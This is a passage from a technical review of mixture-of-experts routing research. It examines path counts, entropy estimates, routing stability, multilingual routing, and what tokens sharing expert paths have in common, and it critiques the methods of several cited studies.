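The most detailed path counts come from Gu and colleagues, who wanted to reduce the number of paths. In their design, PathMoE, consecutive layers share a router. The best version divides 24 layers into six blocks of four and gives each block a single router matrix, while every layer keeps its own 16 experts. Because an element's vector changes only somewhat from layer to layer, the shared matrix tends to send it to the expert with the same number several times in a row, though the number can still change as the vector does.

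They compared this model with an ordinary one that has a separate router in every layer, recording the top-1 paths of 7.18 million tokens. The last two rows below follow from their counts:

| | Separate routers | One router per four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct paths | 6,263,708 | 5,109,282 |
| Path entropy | 22.20 bits | 21.14 bits |
| Effective number of paths | 4.82 million | 2.31 million |
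| Tokens whose path had already appeared | 0.92 million | 2.07 million |
| Tokens alone on their path | at least 74% | at least 42% |

To get the last row, let s be the number of paths with a single token. The other U − s paths have at least two tokens each, so T is at least s + 2(U − s), which means s is at least 2U − T.

Relative to the number of tokens, the ordinary model's paths are hardly clustered. Covering just half of the seven million tokens takes its 2.67 million most common paths, and in PathMoE it takes at least 1.52 million. Gu and colleagues conclude that tokens "naturally cluster into a small fraction of paths", which is true as a fraction of the 10²⁹ possible paths. But it would be true of any routing, because seven million tokens can take at most seven million paths, less than one part in 10²² of the total.

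The entropy estimates have a similar problem. Entropy is highest when every token has its own path, and for this sample that gives

$$\log_2(7.18 \times 10^6) \approx 22.8 \text{ bits}$$

A network with a true path entropy of 40 bits and one with 90 bits would both score about 22.8 bits, the ceiling for this sample size. The ordinary model's 22.20 bits is so close to the ceiling that it mostly reflects the size of the sample. Doubling the number of tokens would raise the ceiling by one bit and would probably raise the estimate too. By the Good–Turing estimate, the share of tokens that are alone on their path approximates the chance that the next token takes a new path. For the ordinary model, that chance is at least 74%.

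The comparison between the models is more reliable than either figure, because both models processed the same number of tokens. PathMoE concentrates tokens on fewer paths, and its coverage curve rises faster. It is less clear that sharing routers "halves the effective path space", as Gu and colleagues put it, since the ratio could change with a larger sample. They also trained PathMoE without the load-balancing penalty but kept it for the ordinary model. Removing the penalty can send more tokens to some experts than to others, which also lowers path entropy, although they report that PathMoE's experts stayed balanced.

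Paths repeat more often than chance would predict in both models. If each token took one of the 10²⁹ possible paths at random, we would expect no repeats. A stricter comparison accounts for tokens' tendency to keep the same matched label from one layer to the next, as 62% do in the ordinary model. Suppose each token starts at a random expert, keeps its label with a probability of 62% at each layer, and otherwise moves to one of the other 15 at random. Only about 800 pairs among 7.18 million tokens would then share a full path, far too few to explain the 0.92 million repeats. The rest may come from repeated phrases or from favoured routes between particular experts.

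In PathMoE, 85.6% of tokens keep their label. The same calculation predicts about 5.5 million distinct paths, close to the 5.1 million observed. Much of the extra repetition in PathMoE could therefore come from tokens keeping their label, without any further organisation of the paths. The estimate is rough because the calculation treats all changes of expert as equally likely, which they surely aren't.

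### Consistency along one path

Gu and colleagues also report a "path consistency" of about 79% for PathMoE and 48% for the ordinary model. This measure compares the top-4 experts of a single token in neighbouring layers, so it doesn't show how similarly the network treats different inputs. Two tokens can both be perfectly consistent and have no experts in common, for example if one uses experts 1 to 4 in every layer and the other uses experts 5 to 8.

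The figures are still well above chance, since two random sets of four experts out of 16 have an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.16. However, matching the labels raises the score even without training. PathMoE's "11% lower" routing entropy also describes individual tokens, measuring how widely each token spreads its visits over the 16 labels. Path entropy drops by about 5%, from 22.20 to 21.14 bits.

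### Shorter paths repeat more

The problem of sample size disappears if one looks at fewer layers. With 16 experts per layer and 7.18 million tokens, the possibilities are as follows:

| Layers compared | Possible paths | Tokens per possible path | Highest possible entropy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 449,000 | 4 bits |
| 4 | 65,536 | 110 | 16 bits |
| 5 | about 1 million | 6.8 | 20 bits |
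| 6 | about 17 million | 0.4 | 22.8 bits |
| 24 | about 10²⁹ | almost zero | 22.8 bits |

Within a single layer, tokens have to share experts, so sharing is not evidence of structure. Over six or more layers, there are more possible paths than tokens, so the number of tokens limits the entropy estimate. Bands of four or five layers avoid both problems. A band of four is one PathMoE block, so comparing path entropy block by block would be a firmer test of the effect of sharing a router.

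Ye and colleagues chose a longer band, layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer. There are about 35 trillion possible top-1 paths through these nine layers. In a sample of about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, they found thousands of groups of tokens with identical paths. With so many possible paths, this repetition is unlikely to be due to a lack of options. But they do not report what share of the tokens belong to these groups, so most tokens could still have unique paths.

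The cluster paths of Kroeger and Bindschaedler are coarser still. They recorded a vision transformer at only four points, with 20 clusters at each of the first three and 100 at the last. Of the 800,000 possible paths, 28,712 occurred, and the 1,000 most common covered 47% of the images. The difference from Gu and colleagues' millions of paths is probably due more to using shorter paths and following whole images instead of tokens than to any difference in how orderly the networks are.

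The choice of layers matters as much as their number. In an early example, *ReSet* (Kemaev, Polykovskiy and Vetrov, 2018) replaced each stage of an ordinary three-stage image network with a pool of five units and an option to skip. A small controller network scored the units five times per stage, and the model added the weighted sum of their outputs to the image's features. Each route therefore applied to a whole image.

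In the first stage, nearly all images had the same routing scores. Later stages used different routes for different classes. Across 10,000 test photographs, the standard deviation of some scores reached 0.3, which is large because the maximum possible for scores between 0 and 1 is 0.5. Kemaev and colleagues suggest that the first stage extracts basic patterns that every image needs, but the controller may instead have settled on one unit early in training and never learned to use the others. Their evidence that later routes follow class comes mainly from looking at a few images alongside the five with the most similar scores.

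The first five routers in the vision network of Cowsik and colleagues also treated nearly all patches alike, as described above. In language models, the early layers are not always the ones that route inputs alike. In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) found that the first layer of a Qwen3.5 model separates different tokens more sharply than the middle layers do. Wang and colleagues found that the last layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost identical sets of experts while reading a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon, but the sets diverged once the model began to answer the question. A layer that routes all prompts alike may therefore route the text that follows quite differently.

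### Small changes to the numbers

In Ma and colleagues' comparison of two software engines, the average token had different experts at about 6 of the model's 48 layers, but 6% of tokens had the same experts at every layer. If each layer had changed independently with a probability of 10%, fewer than 1% of tokens would have kept the same experts throughout, which suggests that the changes are concentrated in certain tokens. *Miles v0.1* (2026) treats such mismatches between engines as routine and describes software for training language models that records the experts used while generating text so that training can replay them.

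Changing one expert per layer has little effect on the average overlap. If 10% of selections swap one expert out of eight, the mean Jaccard overlap is still about 0.98. By another measure, the same change appears to affect nearly every path.

Whether a particular token changes experts depends on its margin. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines this as the gap between the last expert selected and the first one left out:

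$$\gamma_k = g_{(k)} - g_{(k+1)}$$

where g_(k) is the k-th highest router score. If every score moves by less than half the margin, the selected set can't change. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k = 2, the margin is 1, so shifts of up to 0.5 are harmless. A route diagram that marked each selection with its margin would show which turns in a path are secure.

Experiments with artificial noise give very different results. In *L2R* (2026), adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the router's input left a standard router's top-1 expert unchanged 97.4% of the time, and its top-8 sets had a mean overlap of 0.968. A router that first compressed its input to a few dimensions kept its top expert 67.3% of the time. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports a mean overlap of 0.650 for a standard router under noise. The models and noise levels differ, so neither result describes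 MoE routing in general.

Many tokens can change paths even when routing is highly stable at each layer. If 97.4% of tokens keep their top expert at each of 24 layers, and changes are independent across layers, only about 54% keep their whole path.

The total number of tokens each expert receives can't show whether individual tokens keep their routes. *FaceMoE* (2026) presents a face-recognition model with three experts and reports that routing stays stable when an attacker makes small changes to the image. Its evidence is that each expert still receives about a third of the tokens. But each expert would also receive about a third if the attack moved every token from expert 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1, even though every token's route would have changed.

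Path agreement avoids this mistake because it follows each input individually. Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested it on a network that classifies hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Agreement stayed at 97% or more with pixel noise up to a standard deviation of 0.10, was 90% at 0.25, and fell below 40% at higher levels. Accuracy fell more slowly, whether measured against the labels or against the predictions for the clean images, and was still 93% at 0.25.

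Moving the picture had a larger effect than the paper's text implies. The text gives 78% agreement for a 10-degree rotation combined with the strongest scaling, but the results list 87.2% for that combination. The drop to about 78% occurs when the picture shifts by up to 5% of its width and height, with or without rotation:

| Change to the photograph | Path agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10 degrees | 91.6% | 96.3% |
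| Scaling, up to 10% | 90.8% | 95.5% |
| Shift, up to 5% | 80.6% | 91.1% |
| Shift, up to 5%, and scaling, up to 10% | 78.0% | 92.0% |

Kroeger and Bindschaedler suggest using a fall in agreement as an early warning that a network is becoming unreliable. That seems reasonable as a rule of thumb, but the level of agreement depends partly on how many clusters the researcher chooses. With one cluster per layer, agreement would always be 100%, and more clusters create more boundaries for an input to cross. An input near a boundary can change its path when its activations barely move, much as a token with a small margin changes experts.

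### The same content in other words

A program's text can vary while its function stays the same. Hayashi and colleagues had Qwen3.5 write 851 versions of a sorting function in C from a single prompt. They compiled each one and grouped the programs that produced identical machine instructions. Within a group, the programs differed almost entirely in comments and blank lines. The researchers lined up matching positions in the programs and compared which 8 of 256 experts the model used at each of its 40 layers.

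| Positions compared | First layer | Layer 14 | Mean of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same token, equivalent programs | 0.828 | 0.618 | 0.649 |
| Same token, different programs | 0.709 | 0.485 | 0.483 |
| Different tokens, equivalent programs | 0.087 | 0.223 | 0.179 |
| Different tokens, different programs | 0.101 | 0.223 | 0.175 |

An overlap of 0.649 corresponds to sharing roughly six of the eight experts, and 0.483 to about five. Even in equivalent programs, then, a different comment or blank line earlier in the program can change about two experts per layer. Changing the software had a much smaller effect in Ma and colleagues' test, although that was on a different Qwen model. In the first layer, routing depends almost entirely on the token. By the middle layers, context has made the same token's routes less alike and different tokens' routes more alike, which contradicts an earlier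 claim, based on a model called OpenMoE, that context hardly affects routing at all.

Hayashi and colleagues compare these figures with a random baseline of 0.016, which makes even 0.175 look high. That baseline assumes the model uses all 256 experts equally, but at layer 14 one expert ran for 67% of tokens and another never ran. Two unrelated tokens would share the popular expert about 45% of the time, so that expert alone would add an average of about 0.45 shared experts per pair, more than the 0.25 expected in total from random sets of eight. A better baseline would draw experts at random in proportion to how often the model uses them.

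They also followed 20 pairs of programs whose text was identical up to a single word. At steps where both programs had the same token, the overlap fell from 0.578 just after the split to 0.294 about 200 steps later. Part of this decline must come from the programs becoming misaligned, so that a bracket in one loop is compared with a bracket in a different loop.

Mathematical solutions vary more freely than these programs. Wang and colleagues collected solutions to 30 competition problems from 60 source models and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that accounts for 80% of its routing, then computed the Jaccard overlap between sets. Solutions to the same problem from different source models overlapped by about 60%, no more than solutions to different problems from the same source model. Repeated solutions to one problem from the same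 source model overlapped far more. A source model's style, or its choice of method, evidently affects which experts are used about as much as the problem does.

A smaller test compared prompts that asked a model to explain the same concept in plain and in mathematical language. The model routed both prompts to nearly the same experts. Once it started answering, the similarity held for some questions and fell sharply for others. Prompts in such tests share most of their words, so their similar routes provide little evidence about how paraphrasing affects routing. Nobody seems to have compared the full paths of matching tokens across paraphrases of ordinary prose.

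Translation has had more attention. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, used parallel texts in English and 12 other languages with four MoE models. Languages split text into tokens differently, so matching tokens one by one is difficult. They instead averaged the routing weights over each passage at each layer, giving one distribution q per passage, and compared translations using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

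$$D_{JS}(q,q') = H\left(\frac{q+q'}{2}\right) - \frac{H(q)+H(q')}{2}$$

H is entropy in bits. The divergence is 0 if the two passages use the experts in the same proportions and 1 if they share no experts. Bandarkar and colleagues also adjust it to account for routing becoming more concentrated in later layers.

Models routed other languages most like English in the middle layers and less like it in the first and last, with some exceptions. Phi-3.5-MoE, for example, sent all languages to the same few experts in its first layer. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) finds the same pattern between English, Chinese and Arabic. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) also finds this pattern in two models, where the overlap falls almost to zero in deep layers.

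Routes for a language are also more similar to those for English when the model understands that language better. In the middle layers of OLMoE, a model trained mainly on English, the correlation between a language's routing divergence from English and the model's reading-comprehension score in that language was between −0.80 and −0.95. For gpt-oss-20b it was weaker, between −0.40 and −0.60. Related languages also have similar routes, which explains a small part of the correlation.

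Averages over a passage can match even if no two corresponding tokens take the same route. This limitation also applies to *RA-MoE* (2026), which identifies experts that a model uses for grade-school mathematics and finds that they receive 18.4% of the routing weight in English, 18.3% in Chinese and 17.5% in Spanish. The comparison uses only problems that the model solved in all three languages but failed in Japanese, so the result applies to translations the model handled successfully, not to translation in general.

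Bandarkar and colleagues also measured variation between elements. They drew 500 random pairs of tokens from each passage and computed the Jaccard overlap between the experts each token used. Tokens in other languages generally had more similar experts than tokens in English, especially in the last layers. They suggest that the models have many experts for English and only a few for all other languages. Two Bengali tokens may therefore share experts in a late layer simply because both are Bengali.

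### Different training runs

There is less evidence about training seeds. *PRISM* (2026) describes an MoE vision model that learns from several existing models, called teachers, and records how often each expert is used for each teacher. After the Hungarian algorithm matches each run's experts to those of the first run, every run shows the same broad division of experts among teachers, with more mixing in the deepest layer.

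This result is more encouraging than the near-zero agreement that Cook and colleagues found between their networks before adding training penalties. But the matching makes the runs look more alike, and the evidence consists of heat maps that readers must compare by eye. The teachers also create the same strong pressure in every run to divide up the experts. And totals per teacher don't show whether a given image patch would take corresponding routes in two runs.

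A test could compare two networks without matching their experts by looking at pairs of tokens. It would take pairs that share an expert in one network and count how many also share one at the same layer of the other. With 16 equally busy experts and top-1 routing, about 6% of these pairs would also share an expert if the networks were unrelated, and all of them would if the routing differed only in how the experts were numbered. Each pair should consist of two different words, since repeated words tend to share experts even without training.

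## What elements on the same path have in common

Tokens share paths more often than chance would predict, so the routers must be responding to something they have in common. Researchers have proposed five candidates: the token's identity, its grammatical role, its meaning in context, the topic of the text, and the closeness of the tokens' hidden states. A hidden state is the running vector that the router receives for a token at a given layer. The word "bank" in a sentence about a river shows how the candidates differ:

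| What tokens on a path share | Token that should take the same path as "bank" (river) |
|---|---|
| Identity | "bank" in a sentence about loans |
| Grammatical role | "table", another noun |
| Meaning in context | "shore" |
| Topic | "flooded", in the same article about rivers |
| Close hidden states | Any token whose vector is similar at that layer |

These properties usually occur together. Copies of a word tend to have the same role and meaning, and some words are much more common in one subject than another. A good test therefore changes one property while keeping the others fixed, but most published studies do this only partly.

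### Topic and vocabulary

Despite their name, the experts in the model described in *Mixtral of Experts* showed little sign of specialising by subject. The model has eight experts per layer. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) counted how often each expert in the first, middle and last layers processed text from different parts of The Pile, a large collection of documents. The proportions were very similar for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only a set of artificial mathematics problems differed slightly. More recently, Lasy and colleagues found that routing hardly varies between subsets of The Pile.

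Jiang and colleagues found that neighbouring tokens often share experts. In the middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 24–28% of the time, about twice the 12.5% expected by chance. In the first layer, they did so only about 14% of the time. *Patterns behind Chaos* (2025) finds the same tendency in the higher layers of four newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Consecutive tokens are rarely the same word, so the agreement in later layers probably comes from their shared context.

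Even when an expert seems to specialise in a topic, vocabulary may be the reason. *OpenMoE* (2024) describes a model with 32 experts per MoE layer, in which expert 21 receives somewhat more code and mathematics than other text. The router tends to send it "=", "and" and line breaks, which are common in both. If such tokens made up 15% of code and 3% of ordinary prose, and all of them went to expert 21, it would get 12 percentage points more of the code than of the prose, even if the router had no information about the subject.

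Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found a link between a text's topic and the neurons that contribute most, which vocabulary does not fully explain. They studied the individual neurons that make up each expert in six models. For each kind of text, such as medicine or code, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that contributed most to the experts' output. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples of different kinds. Most of this gap remained when they considered only tokens that occur in every kind of text.

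Routing followed the same division. Experts with an unusually large share of the neurons specific to one kind of text received 4 to 26 percentage points more of the routing on that kind than on others. But these experts also process other text, which may be why Jiang and colleagues saw so little difference between subjects. The result doesn't reflect topic alone, because the kinds of text included Chinese and multiple-choice questions and so also differed in language and format.

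### The same token in different contexts

The pattern is much clearer when *OpenMoE* sorts the routing by token. The fragment "ed" goes mostly to a few fixed experts, although it ends many different words. Expert 31 receives "can", "will" and "would", and expert 30 receives "have", "has" and "had". The paper concludes that routing depends on the token's identity and not on higher-level meaning.

These preferences also formed early and were almost identical in all the saved versions of the model, even though the share of code in the training text fell from about half to a fifth. *OpenMoE* suggests that once an expert has learned to process a token, sending the token elsewhere makes predictions worse, so training sends it back. The developers saved the model only once every 200 billion tokens, so they could not see when the preferences first appeared.

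DeepSeek-MoE has similar preferences for particular tokens, but Mixtral does not. According to *OpenMoE*, this is because Mixtral probably started as an ordinary model and learned to represent meaning before routers were added. Nobody has confirmed that explanation.

We can learn little about any one occurrence of a token from its average preferences. If "ed" went to the same expert in 60% of sentences and to various others in the rest, a plot of the averages would show a strong preference, even though context changed the route in 40% of sentences. Hayashi and colleagues point out that *OpenMoE* does not compare individual occurrences in different contexts. In their own comparison of computer programs, described earlier, copies of a token shared fewer experts in the middle layers than in the first.

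Identity explains the routes of some tokens better than others, because context did not affect all tokens equally. Between programs that compile to identical instructions, copies of a punctuation mark had an average overlap of 0.67, compared with 0.52 for copies of a number. Wang and colleagues suspect that context had so little effect in OpenMoE because the model had not trained for long enough, but they did not test this.

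### Predicting grammar from a path

A token's part of speech can often be predicted from its path, which suggests that routers respond to grammar. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, recorded the paths of about 116,000 tokens from English sentences in six models. They trained a small network to choose among 15 parts of speech using only the experts each token visited. Its accuracy ranged from 75% for OLMoE to 89% for Phi-3.5-MoE. Keeping only the top-1 expert at each layer lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points.

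A much simpler method, guessing each word's most common part of speech without using the path, did better and was right 91% of the time. Antoine and colleagues note that the comparison is uneven because their network does not receive the word. But Nuriyev and Kulp's decoders showed that the word can often be recovered from the path, so the network may have learned which paths belong to common words and which part of speech those words usually have.

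The way Antoine and colleagues split their data makes this more likely. They assigned tokens to the training and test sets at random, so copies of a word could appear in both. Even the two halves of one occurrence of "humanities" could end up in different sets. In three of the models, removing the early layers from the path also harmed the predictions more than removing the late ones, as we would expect if the network relied on word identity.

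However, the network received the path as a list of arbitrary expert numbers, and a better encoding might have revealed more. A more decisive test would use words with several roles, such as "run", and check whether the noun and the verb can be told apart by their paths. Measuring accuracy on words that never appeared in training would also help.

### Words with more than one meaning

*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) compares pairs of sentences that contain the same word, used in the same sense in some pairs and in different senses in others. In every model tested, the two uses of the word shared fewer experts when their senses differed. The effect was largest in the middle layers.

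The word is the same in every pair, so word identity cannot explain this difference, but topic still could. Two sentences about river banks probably share more vocabulary than one about rivers and one about finance. The same problem affects an example in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), where "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "bank" in "The central bank" share only a quarter of their experts at the first two routing steps and half at the third. A sentence such as "The bank bought land on the river bank" would keep the topic nearly constant while changing the sense.

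### Similar vectors, similar experts

Wang and colleagues offer the more general explanation mentioned earlier, that tokens with similar hidden states must get similar router scores, whatever the reason for the similarity. Their full bound also takes account of the data:

$$\lVert P h_i - P h_j \rVert \le \lVert P\,\Pi_r \rVert\, \lVert \Pi_r (h_i - h_j) \rVert + \lVert P (I - \Pi_r)(h_i - h_j) \rVert$$

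where P is the router's matrix, h_i and h_j are the hidden states of two tokens, and I is the identity matrix. Π_r keeps only the r directions that account for most of the hidden states' size. The last term covers all the other directions and is small if those r directions capture nearly everything. The bound is then much tighter than one that considers the router without the data.

To test it, they compared every pair of tokens from 16 web texts in the middle layer of five models. They plotted the distance between each pair's hidden states against the distance between their router scores, and the points formed a triangle. Tokens with close hidden states always had close scores, but tokens with distant hidden states could have close or distant scores.

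Whole texts showed a similar pattern in a sample of 100 general web pages and 100 mathematical texts. Texts with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts. Pairs of one web page and one mathematical text tended to have less similar hidden states, which could explain why routing sometimes follows topic.

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues call similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. The triangle supports only the claim that they are sufficient, since tokens with dissimilar hidden states can share experts too. That claim is also true of any router that works by matrix multiplication, including a random one. It is therefore compatible with explanations based on identity, grammar or meaning, any of which could make two hidden states similar.

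Training can affect which similarities between tokens influence their routes. Wang and colleagues model each hidden state as μ + ξ_i, where μ is common to all tokens and ξ_i is specific to token i. If μ raised some experts' scores more than others, all tokens would tend to go to the same experts. They prove for a simplified case that the load-balancing penalty pushes the router to give μ the same score for every expert. Once it does, μ no longer affects how the experts rank, so only the differences between tokens affect the route.

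In gpt-oss-20b, hidden states become more alike in deeper layers, but the router's outputs stay varied and its weights respond less to the direction the hidden states share. The router weights in Trinity-Mini-Base, which does not use the penalty, don't suppress this direction. The two models were also trained with different optimisers, the procedures that adjust the weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

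### What the router can and cannot use

Two distant tokens can get the same scores if they differ only in ways that the router's matrix ignores. Ye and colleagues separate these ignored differences from those that can affect the scores. They apply singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions to which a matrix responds, to the router's matrix R:

$$R = U \Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad h^{\text{vis}} = V V^{\top} h, \qquad h^{\text{blind}} = h - V V^{\top} h$$

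The columns of V are the directions that affect the scores. The visible part, h^vis, is the portion of the hidden state along those directions, and the blind part, h^blind, is the rest. For example, if a router has two experts with weights (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a token with the hidden state (4, 1, 7) gets scores of 8 and 1. Its visible part is (4, 1, 0) and its blind part is (0, 0, 7). Changing the 7 to any other number doesn't affect the scores, but the selected expert still receives that number.

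The visible part is small in real models, with at most 32 of the 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues also found that routers give the most weight to dimensions that already have large values. A simple classifier using only the 2% of dimensions with the largest values predicted the top-1 expert 38–78% of the time, compared with 1–4% for a random 2%.

They then trained classifiers to predict the current and next experts from each part:

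| Part of the hidden state | Top-1 expert at this layer | Top-1 expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | about 99% | about 35% |
| Blind | about 67% | about 65–75% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that each layer's experts turn the blind part into the signal that guides the next router. They call the visible part "control" and the blind part "content", and say that control rotates from layer to layer while content accumulates. As evidence, they report that between neighbouring layers the visible part changes considerably, while the blind part has a cosine similarity of about 0.75–0.90.

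Some of this contrast follows from the definitions. Each router has its own visible directions, so the visible part can change completely even if the hidden state does not. For two unrelated routers with N experts each and a fixed hidden state with D dimensions, the expected cosine similarity between the visible parts is roughly N/D, or about 0.01 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.06 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Low similarity therefore shows that neighbouring routers respond to different directions, but not that the model has rewritten the information between them.

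The two parts are also correlated, so the blind part predicts the current choice of expert about two thirds of the time even though it cannot influence that choice. A feature that a classifier finds in the blind part could therefore also be in the visible part.

Ye and colleagues searched both the visible and blind parts for the language of the text, the token's identity and its position, and found all three mainly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. They conclude that these surface features do not drive routing through most of the network. But the blind part of gpt-oss-20b has nearly 90 times as many dimensions as the visible part, so it would probably contain more information about almost anything. They do not report comparing the visible part with an equal number of randomly chosen directions.

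Hayashi and colleagues found that even in the middle layers of Qwen3.5, copies of a token shared far more experts than different tokens did, so token identity, or something closely linked to it, still made a large difference there.

### Three uses of a colon

The drawing of 500 colons by Ye and colleagues is their clearest example of context changing a whole path, because the token is the same in all three bundles. But the surrounding text changes along with the colon's function. Ye and colleagues used several language models to write the examples. The type annotations come from program code, such as "a: int", the introductory colons follow phrases such as "the following information", and the time separators follow digits. A router that responded only to the kind of text, or to the token just before the colon, could produce the same three bundles.

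Python allows a stricter test because it also uses colons to open blocks, separate keys from values and mark ranges. Comparing these uses within similar programs would hold the type of text constant. Measuring the distance between the bundles would also help, since Ye and colleagues rely only on the drawing.

### Are paths monosemantic?

Ye and colleagues claim that paths are monosemantic, meaning that each one handles a single kind of input, even though individual experts are polysemantic. Their evidence is groups of tokens that take identical paths through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. One group contains "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish "grasa" (fat) and a Chinese word for blood lipids. A third contains "Adidas", "McDonald" and the Chinese name of Lenovo.

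Token identity does not easily explain these groups, because the words look nothing alike. Gu and colleagues likewise found paths for names, speech verbs and expressions of time in their own models. Ye and colleagues describe the groups they display as representative of thousands, but they do not explain how they chose which groups to display.

The share of tokens in such groups also matters, but it is unreported. For example, 5,000 groups of 20 tokens would contain only 1% of the 10 million tokens. Most of the others could be alone on their paths, and a path with only one token is monosemantic by default.

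Their numerical test does not use actual expert paths. They instead used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort tokens into 32 clusters at each layer, and grouped tokens that were in the same clusters throughout layers 8 to 16. They did this separately for the visible part, the blind part and the whole hidden state, since only the visible part determines real paths. They then sampled 100 groups from each, removed those that an automated scorer judged uninterpretable, and counted the distinct tokens among ten examples from each remaining group:

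| Clusters based on | Groups judged interpretable | Distinct tokens in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | at least 95% | 4.3 |
| Blind part | at least 95% | 1.1 |
| Whole hidden state | at least 95% | 1.4 |

The abstract describes the visible clusters as "substantially more monosemantic than those in the full representation". The table doesn't support that wording, because nearly all the groups passed the screen whichever part they came from. Even a group of ten copies of "cholesterol" is fully monosemantic. The groups from the visible part are more varied, since they contain different tokens with something in common. That makes them more interesting and is evidence of abstraction, but it doesn't show that they are more monosemantic.

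The variety may be smaller than it looks, because language models often have separate tokens for "Overseas", "overseas" and "overseas" with a space before it, so 4.3 distinct tokens could represent fewer than four words. The visible part also has far fewer dimensions. Repeating the clustering on 32 randomly chosen directions would show whether the variety depends on what the router uses or only on having less information to tell tokens apart.

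The most important missing control is a random router. Ye and colleagues could replace each router's matrix with random numbers, find which expert would rank first for the same hidden states, and group tokens by the resulting paths. Random routers tend to keep similar vectors together, as Cowsik and colleagues found with image patches in an untrained network. If gpt-oss-20b gives "overseas" and its Chinese translations similar hidden states, a random router might group them too. The coherent paths would then reflect how the model represents words, and its trained routers would add nothing special.

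Requiring tokens to match at all nine layers would narrow the groups in either case, so tokens that share a long path will be very similar even if no single layer is precise.

*Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a simpler control for single experts. It measures how much a token's top-1 expert reveals about the token's semantic group, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares this with the score after shuffling the experts among tokens. The paper's own model scored 0.143 above the shuffled baseline, while one alternative scored only 0.0006 above it. Shuffling accounts for some experts receiving more tokens than others, but it breaks every connection between tokens and experts. Even a random router would probably score above the shuffled baseline, so a path analysis needs both controls.

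### Patches from the same photograph

The same question applies to image patches, with objects and textures in place of words. *RD-ViT* (May 2026) routes patches in a network that labels each part of an image by category. The paper reports that the experts come to specialise by category without explicit instruction. The training labels encourage this, though, because they specify each part's category.

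*LG-FiLM* (November 2026) tests whether routing helps by adapting to each patch or to the whole picture. Its network turns raw camera data into finished photographs, using routing weights that can vary across the image. One expert has a weight of 0.71 on a vehicle, while another has 0.45 on fallen leaves. Learned routing improves the reconstruction by 0.53 decibels, a logarithmic measure of accuracy. Shuffling the weights among locations in the same image loses only 0.03 decibels of that gain, and replacing them with their average over the image loses about the same. Nearly all the benefit of the weights in this network therefore comes from adapting to the photograph as a whole, although they may still differ between objects.

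## Why naming the module does not say what it computed

Even a complete account of what the tokens on a path have in common would describe only the modules' inputs, not what the modules do with them. An expert may perform several unrelated functions, and its number in a route doesn't show which one it performed. It also processes the part of the hidden state that doesn't affect routing, as Ye and colleagues point out, so two tokens with the same route can get different outputs.

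A route also doesn't show what information attention has added from other tokens. The word "it" could take the same route in two sentences even if attention has added information about a cat in one and a contract in the other.

### One expert, several unrelated topics

A layer has far fewer experts than text has narrow topics, so each expert has to handle many topics. Lasy and colleagues compare two ways this could happen. In domain specialisation, an expert's topics are related, like anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, while in superposed specialisation they are largely unrelated.

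An expert probably combines unrelated topics because they occur in the same token less often than related topics do. The expert therefore seldom has to process both at once, and they interfere with each other less. The load-balancing penalty described earlier can also encourage this combination.

To test the two accounts, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a few active features from a very long list. An encoder turns the hidden state x into feature activations z, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

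$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

TopK keeps the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the rebuilt vector x̂ as close to x as possible. The autoencoders for OLMoE keep 32 of 32,768 features per token. Because so few are active at a time, a feature tends to respond to something specific, such as words for injuries, so it is easier to label than a single entry of the hidden state.

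The next step was to find the features that lead the router to select a particular expert. Lasy and colleagues start from the expert's margin m_i, which is its router score minus the score it has to beat to enter the top k. They estimate the contribution of feature f to this margin as

$$c_{if} = z_f\, d_f^{\top} \nabla_x m_i(x)$$

where z_f is the feature's activation, d_f is its direction in the decoder, and the gradient measures how the margin responds to small changes in x. A feature ranks highly for an expert if it raises the margin more on tokens that go to the expert than on other tokens. Each feature can count towards only one expert.

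A language model then described each feature in words, and a clustering method sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If each expert had a single domain, its 20 most predictive features should all fall into one group. They actually fell into 11.3 groups on average in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. For 20 features placed at random in 50 groups of equal size, the expected number is

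$$50\left[1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right] \approx 16.6$$

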